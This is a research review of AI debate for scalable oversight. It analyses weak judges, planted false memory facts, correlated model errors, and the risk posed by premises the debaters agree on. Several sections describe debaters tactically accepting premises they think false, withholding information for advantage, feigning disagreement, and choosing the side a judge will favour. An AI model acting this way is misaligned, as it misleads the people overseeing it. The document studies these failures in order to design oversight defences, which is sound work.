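The larger model did worse when it had to find the point of divergence and fill in the rest of the form. On the hardest problems, the structured check approved only 25% of the correct solutions. The model had to do several things at once to complete the form, so the search for the first divergence may not be the cause. Still, anyone who plans to take a judge through a prescribed list of agreed and disputed points should test this against letting the judge read freely.

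The second row matters more for oversight, because a weak judge is no stronger than the models it judges. The small models made their own results worse by checking them. Agrawal and colleagues explain why using a sample of GSM8K problems, where a solution with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time and a solution with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. To justify choosing the lone solution, a checker's approval has to be about 32 times as likely for a right solution as for a wrong one. The larger model's approval was 47.5 times as likely, and the small models' approval was only 1.6 times as likely.

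A weak checker can fail even when it looks at the right evidence. In one problem, a girl earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four. A small model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing. Narrowing a debate to that condition wouldn't have helped such a judge unless the opposing debater also explained the mistake.

Both studies left unanimous answers unchecked, much as a judge would leave stipulated premises unchecked. For each small model in Liu and colleagues' data, about 16% of the answers on which all three solutions agreed were wrong. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, 46.2% of the unanimous answers on JEEBench were wrong, although the small models were seldom unanimous on such hard problems. Repeated samples from one small model are likely to share mistakes more often than two debaters who have examined a premise from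 opposite sides. But a method that acts only when answers differ can't correct a shared mistake, however good the checker is.

### Contradictions settled before the debate

Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, studied contradictions that the debaters might never see. Three copies of a model discussed questions about long conversations, and a fourth judged the discussion. All four relied on a shared memory of facts from the conversations. The experimenters planted false facts that contradicted true ones, and dated each false fact 30 days after the true one. When the memory found a contradiction, it passed on either the highest-ranked fact alone or all the conflicting facts with their sources. The ranking favoured recent facts, which helped the false ones.

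The study scored answers from 0 to 1 by how much their words overlapped with the right answer. On 122 questions with a planted falsehood, passing the contradiction along raised the average score from 0.116 to 0.456 and reduced the number of times the falsehood succeeded from 22 to 7.

The large gain on the altered questions calls for caution because it comes from a single model and from a setting that Khan and colleagues chose after seeing a small gain. They had decided beforehand that at most 40 facts from the memory would be considered for each question. With that limit, the score rose by only 0.084, because the memory seldom retrieved the contradictions. They discovered this afterwards and raised the limit to 200. They had a good reason for the change, and they report both results. On a second set of questions, drawn from Wikipedia passages, the average gain was 0.032, which is compatible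 with no effect. Giving the debaters the entire conversation worked better than any version of the memory, though it cost about 13 times as much.

The gain of 0.34 is also weaker evidence about debate than it seems. Preventing 15 falsehoods out of 122 can account for at most 0.12 of it. Much of the rest probably arose because one of the conflicting facts was always the right answer, and a memory that passed on only one fact often left that one out. Debaters who never see the answer will do badly however well they argue, and so will a judge who sees agreed premises without their evidence.

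The study also tested a filter that scored new facts partly by how well they fitted those already in the memory. The filter rejected only three of the planted facts and marked existing facts as out of date 123 times. With the higher retrieval limit, it lowered the average score by 0.075. The planted facts always referred to people and things already in the memory, but only 53% of the right answers did, so a false claim could look more plausible than a true one. Two debaters who accept a premise because it fits their other beliefs are using much the same test.

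These results need not contradict those for Localized Multi-Agent Debate, in which the copies did well by settling a conflict and moving on. The copies argued about the conflict first and then had to quote evidence, whereas the memory selected a winner largely by date before any argument took place.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

No experiment has run the same debate before a judge weaker than the debaters, both with and without binding agreement on the undisputed premises. The table shows how close each study came to doing so.

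| Study | Who decides | Do claims become binding? | Do the models compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | A weaker model, which nearly always accepts the consensus | No | No |
| Gao and colleagues | The copies themselves | Yes, after they have debated them | No |
| Liu and colleagues | A vote, unless a larger checker prompts a new answer | No | No |
| Agrawal and colleagues | A vote, or a checker of varying strength | No | No |
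| Khan and colleagues | Another copy of the same model | No | No |

The most obvious missing test is one in which judges decide an isolated crux. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from chance takes roughly 200 cases. If only 12 discussions in 619 end with an unresolved dispute, as in Disagreement Resolution, researchers would need about 10,000 disputed questions to collect that many. They would need far fewer if they forbade the models to change their final answers, as in ordinary debate, but let them agree on individual premises.

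Researchers would then need at least three versions of each debate. In the first, the debaters could argue about anything. In the second, they would argue only about the crux but could still challenge premises they had accepted. In the third, they would argue only about the crux and could not challenge those premises. Researchers could measure the effect of narrowing by comparing the first two versions, and the effect of making accepted premises binding by comparing the last two. All three versions would need the same judge and word limit.

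Narrowing should be compared separately because it can remove information the judge needs. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) has models solve puzzles in which every player is a knight, a knave or a spy. The models debate one player's role at a time and are told not to consider the others. If one player's statement is about another, it may be impossible to work out either role separately. Similarly, the leavers' marks in the tutoring case mean little without the other pupils' marks.

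The choice of questions also limits what the existing results can show. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one expert was right, but real debaters may both be wrong. Elasky and colleagues let judges mark both debaters' solutions as incorrect, and a test of stipulation should do the same. It should also include some questions on which the debaters agree from the start but are wrong, because they would then have nothing to argue about.

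## False agreement and the incentives to agree

Two debaters who share a wrong belief will stipulate it in good faith, and the judge can't distinguish their agreement from agreement based on knowledge. Debaters may also accept a premise because they would lose too much by disputing it, or because another model has just asserted it. How much a judge should trust an agreed premise therefore depends on how alike the debaters are and what they gain by agreeing.

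### How often models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models' mistakes overlap. Some overlap is only chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. The study's measure, CAPA, allows for this:

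CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the mistakes are unrelated, and higher scores mean they are more alike. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. A judge like that would probably share the debaters' mistakes too. Goel and colleagues left debate to future work.

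*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong options.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Two debaters with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.4. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous.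 Some sentences were ambiguous enough to divide the people too, so not every "error" was a plain mistake.

Averages over pairs of models can hide questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs.

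Designers can badly underestimate how much correlated errors weaken a consensus. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that relies on a consensus of agents, and concludes that eleven agents, each with a 5% error rate, can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 between their errors. Its own formula gives the consensus an error rate of 4.95% at that correlation, hardly better than a single agent's 5%.

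### Why copies are the worst case

Two copies of a model share any false beliefs they learned from their training data. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* uses self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found that additional copies of a model add little accuracy. They collected about 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 models on 529 questions, and split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied from answer to answer. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, compared with 0.591 for different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by only 1.7%, when unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by 74–79%.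 Three rounds of debate among copies cut the spread of their answers by 93% but left the common error unchanged, so the group looked much surer without being more accurate.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, reaches a similar result in theory. Let K be the score that the better model can reach alone, and η (eta) the value of what only the other model knows. Debate can then add at most

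√(K² + η²) − K

If K is 0.8, debate adds nothing when η is 0, as it is for models with the same knowledge. It adds only 0.006 when η is 0.1, and 0.2 when η is 0.6. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) reports a related argument by Choi and colleagues that identical agents shouldn't be expected to become more accurate by exchanging views on equal terms.

These results compare a debate with what the debaters could do alone, and don't cover a judge who knows less than they do. Such a judge can still learn a good deal from two copies of a model, as human judges did from two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Copies fail on the premises that the model itself gets wrong, and those are the premises that make stipulation dangerous.

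### The arithmetic of twenty agreed premises

Suppose the debaters agree on 20 premises, and each has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so there is about a 33% chance that at least one is false.

The 2% itself depends on how alike the debaters are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (rho), then

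false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the debaters consider 100 premises, 20 of which are false. Each debater accepts all the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The table shows how the correlation between their errors affects a list of 20 premises that both accept.

| Correlation between debaters' errors | False premises that both accept | Share of agreed premises that are false | At least one false in 20 |
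|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.9% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 2.0% | 33% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.4% | 39% |

The debaters are equally careful in every row, yet the risk of a false list rises from 5% to 39%.

Errors can also be correlated, because several premises may rest on the same source. In the tutoring case, one faulty file could make the analysis wrong about earlier scores, attendance and dropouts at once. The next table keeps each premise's chance of being false at 2% and varies how the errors cluster. It also shows what happens if the judge picks five of the 20 premises at random and checks them without error.

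| How errors fall | At least one false | Audit finds one | Share of false lists caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 33% | 9.6% | 29% |
| In four groups of five, each all true or all false | 7.8% | 6.3% | 81% |
| All 20 together | 2% | 2% | 100% |

The average number of false premises is 0.4 in every row. When errors cluster, fewer lists contain a false premise, but those that do contain more of them, so the audit catches these lists more often. With independent errors, the audit misses 71% of the lists that contain a false premise. Passing it is weak evidence that a list is sound, since the 15 unchecked premises still have a 26% chance of including a false one. A judge who knows which premises share a source can do better by checking one from each group. In the second row, four such checks would catch every error.

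How the debaters answer may affect the clustering. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable clustering across questions when a model's answers were drawn independently, but some when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. Debaters who mark a whole list in one reply are probably closer to the second case.

Nobody has measured the error rate for stipulations in a real debate. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues on three sets of claims, typically 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. However, half the claims in those tests were false, and the models answered yes or no without reasoning first. A list drawn from a competent analysis should have a much lower error rate, but 2% may still be optimistic.

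### Accepting a premise that hurts

In a zero-sum debate, a premise that helps one side hurts the other. If both debaters estimated their chances of winning the same way, no agreement could improve both their chances, so they would agree only on premises that didn't affect the result. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) explicitly assumes that both debaters will argue against each other in earnest. A debater who wants to win may still have reasons to accept a damaging premise.

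One reason for false agreement is lack of space. Suppose the attacker in the tutoring case has 150 words and wins 60% of the time by using them all on the dropouts. Using 60 of them on the marking instead would lower the chance of winning on the dropouts to 50%, but add a separate chance, m, of winning on the marking. The attacker's overall chance would be 1 − 0.5 × (1 − m), which is better than 60% only if m is above 20%. If the judge would recognise a false premise about marking half the time, and would never reject a true one, the attacker would do better to accept the premise unless it is more than 40% likely to be false. The judge could therefore see a premise marked "agreed" that the attacker thought was almost 40% likely to be false.

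Denying a premise can also hurt a debater's credibility. If the attacker disputes the lottery without evidence, the judge may be less likely to trust its argument about the dropouts, where the evidence is good. Accepting a premise can also direct the judge's attention. By agreeing that both groups sat the same test, the attacker invites the judge to ask whether that test suited the programme.

The defender's acceptance is even weaker evidence that a premise is true, because all eight agreed premises support the analysis and the defender would accept them either way. The attacker is therefore the only check on false premises. One honest, well-informed debater is guaranteed to keep them off the list, but that guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who accepts premises for tactical reasons.

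Instructions have a large effect on how much agreement debaters report. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions and told them, turn by turn, to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The models reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones, yet in over 90% of comparisons their last answer was the same as their first. The questions had no right answers, so the study doesn't measure accuracy, but it does suggest that the length of a list of stipulations could depend on how the prompt is worded. A designer could ask for the list under both friendly and hostile instructions and keep only the premises that the debaters accept each time.

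Making the debaters compete harder creates a different problem, because it can lead them to withhold information. In Young's model, two debaters who each hold part of the answer can share what they know or withhold it to gain an advantage. If sharing is worth 10 points to the joint answer and withholding is worth 6, both will withhold when the bonus for doing so is above 4 points. In the tutoring case, one debater might know which pupils left and the other might know their earlier marks, and the judge needs both.

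### Disputing what a model believes

The opposite fault is feigned disagreement, in which a debater disputes a premise because of its assigned side rather than from doubt. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked for this by first recording four models' usual answers to 145 moral and other contentious questions. Before some debates, they described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's usual answer and asked the model which side it preferred to defend. The models tended to pick the side the judge would like.

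The models were more persuasive when they argued for their usual answer. But when another AI model compared their arguments in pairs, it gave higher ratings to the arguments against their usual answer, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge therefore can't rely on how well an argument is presented to tell whether the debater believes it. The questions had no correct answers and one AI model decided all the debates, so the results don't show whether judges are better at finding the truth when debaters argue for what they believe.

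If two copies of a model take opposite sides on a question that the model reliably answers the same way, one of them has to argue against that answer. It may then use up words disputing premises it would accept if asked neutrally. Letting debaters choose their sides, as Kenton and colleagues did in one version of their 2024 experiments, avoids this, but a model may then choose whichever side it expects the judge to favour.

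Feigned opposition is also useful because it gives a debater a reason to look for faults in a premise that both copies believe. *TRACE* (2026) includes a critic rewarded for finding faults among its four conditions for a worthwhile debate, along with separate roles, varied knowledge and an outside adjudicator. It reports that panels of one model drift into premature agreement when separate roles are the only condition met. A reasonable compromise is to add one question per premise before assigning sides, asking each model how likely the premise is, and then show the judge those estimates beside the arguments.

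### Giving way without a reason

Models can also come to agree without any incentive to do so. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven providers whether pieces of code were correct. At first they were unanimous on 39.5% of the pieces. After each model had seen the others' verdicts and short extracts from their reasoning, they were unanimous on 95.2%, but their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the discussion, at least one model had dissented from about two thirds of the wrong verdicts, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous.

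In Shu's control experiments, most of the rise in unanimity occurred without peer pressure. Asking the models to look again, without showing them any other model's verdict, produced 79.6% of the rise. Showing them the verdicts without reasons produced 91.5%. The reasons added only 4.3 percentage points. Shu discarded more than half of the original 600 pieces of code because at least one model's reply was unreadable, and these were disproportionately the contested ones, so the exact figures describe easier cases. Even so, a judge has little reason to think that models agree because of a good argument.

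Speaking order also matters. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups adopted a misinformed member's answer in 0–17% of cases when that member spoke first, and in 24–62% when it spoke last. Debaters should therefore mark the premises before seeing each other's marks. Some evidence also supports requiring a reason with each acceptance. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) describes a rule that agents must name a ground before adopting an answer. On one set of questions, agents ended up with no reasoning in 5.0% of cases under ordinary debate and 0.3% under this rule.

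### What the remedies cost

Choosing debaters from different developers, the obvious remedy for shared mistakes, helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, they found that the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, false agreement rose slightly. The formula shows why, since a higher error rate can offset a lower correlation. If two debaters each overlook 10% of false premises, with a correlation of 0.36, both overlook the same premise in 4.2% of cases. Replacing one with an outsider that overlooks 15% might lower the correlation to 0.26, but the rate at which both overlook a false premise would be 4.3%.

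A different model of equal ability is still worth adding. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that mixing different agents made groups less likely to lock into a biased answer. In the estimation study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, though no mixture beat the best single model. The gap between the same-model correlation (0.906) and the different-model correlation (0.591) is much larger than the gap between model families, so replacing a copy with a different model probably matters more than choosing a different developer.

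Random audits take time and some skill. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment in which a judge could ask a fact-checking model about claims made in debates over fictional worlds. The dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates when the stronger judge could check nothing, 9.4% when it could check two claims, and none when it could check 20, although only 39 debates allowed that many. The checker sometimes rejected a true claim, and the judge sometimes gave a debater credit for a claim that was true but irrelevant. An auditor of stipulations should therefore compare each premise directly with the source, and shouldn't treat a pass as support for the debater's whole case. The rules should make the audit compulsory, since some judges in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues checked much less once a critic had spoken.

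A targeted audit would find more false premises than a random one. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on models' internal activity to rank the claims that two models both accepted. Depending on the set of claims, 31–48% of the top-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5–18% of claims chosen at random. The detector did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of claims, and it needs access to the models' internals. Ranking claims by how uncertain the readings were worked nearly as well on familiar material, so a judge without that access could try starting with the premises the debaters are least confident about.

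The judge can also check for shared errors easily, without an answer key, by asking each debater separately about a premise and about its opposite. If both debaters accept both statements, they share an error, even if the judge can't tell which statement is false. Suppose two models wrongly accept the same 10 statements out of 100, and both also accept the opposite of 6 of them. The test catches those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where the models are consistently wrong.

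A right to reopen premises protects against early mistakes, but debaters can abuse it to delay or change the subject. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, examined 6,925 debates among three copies of one model. Discussion turned a correct majority into a wrong one in 253 of them. Keeping every group to its first majority answer would have prevented 251 of these losses, but it would also have blocked 804 corrections. This is only indirect evidence about premises, because the copies were revising final answers without an opponent, but it counts against making early agreement final.

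A workable rule would let a debater reopen a premise by quoting a line of the record that conflicts with it, give the opponent the same number of words to reply, and deduct words from the challenger's allowance if the challenge fails. In the tutoring case, only the attacker has a reason to challenge a premise, and an attacker who also believes a false premise won't challenge it. So the judge needs to be able to reopen any premise without being asked.

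Debaters could be penalised for denying what later proves true, as under the cost-shifting rules in American courts. This would discourage feigned disagreement but make false agreement worse. In the earlier example, the attacker challenged the marking only if the chance of success was above 20%. If a failed challenge also carried a penalty equivalent to losing five percentage points in the chance of winning, that threshold would rise to about 27%. If the judge recognised false premises only half the time, the attacker would then accept a premise that was 54% likely to be false.

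A matching penalty for accepting a premise that an audit shows to be false would counter the incentive to agree. It would have to apply to both the attacker and the defender. Otherwise, an attacker who suspects the marking is flawed can accept it, argue only about the dropouts, and leave the judge to find the mistake.
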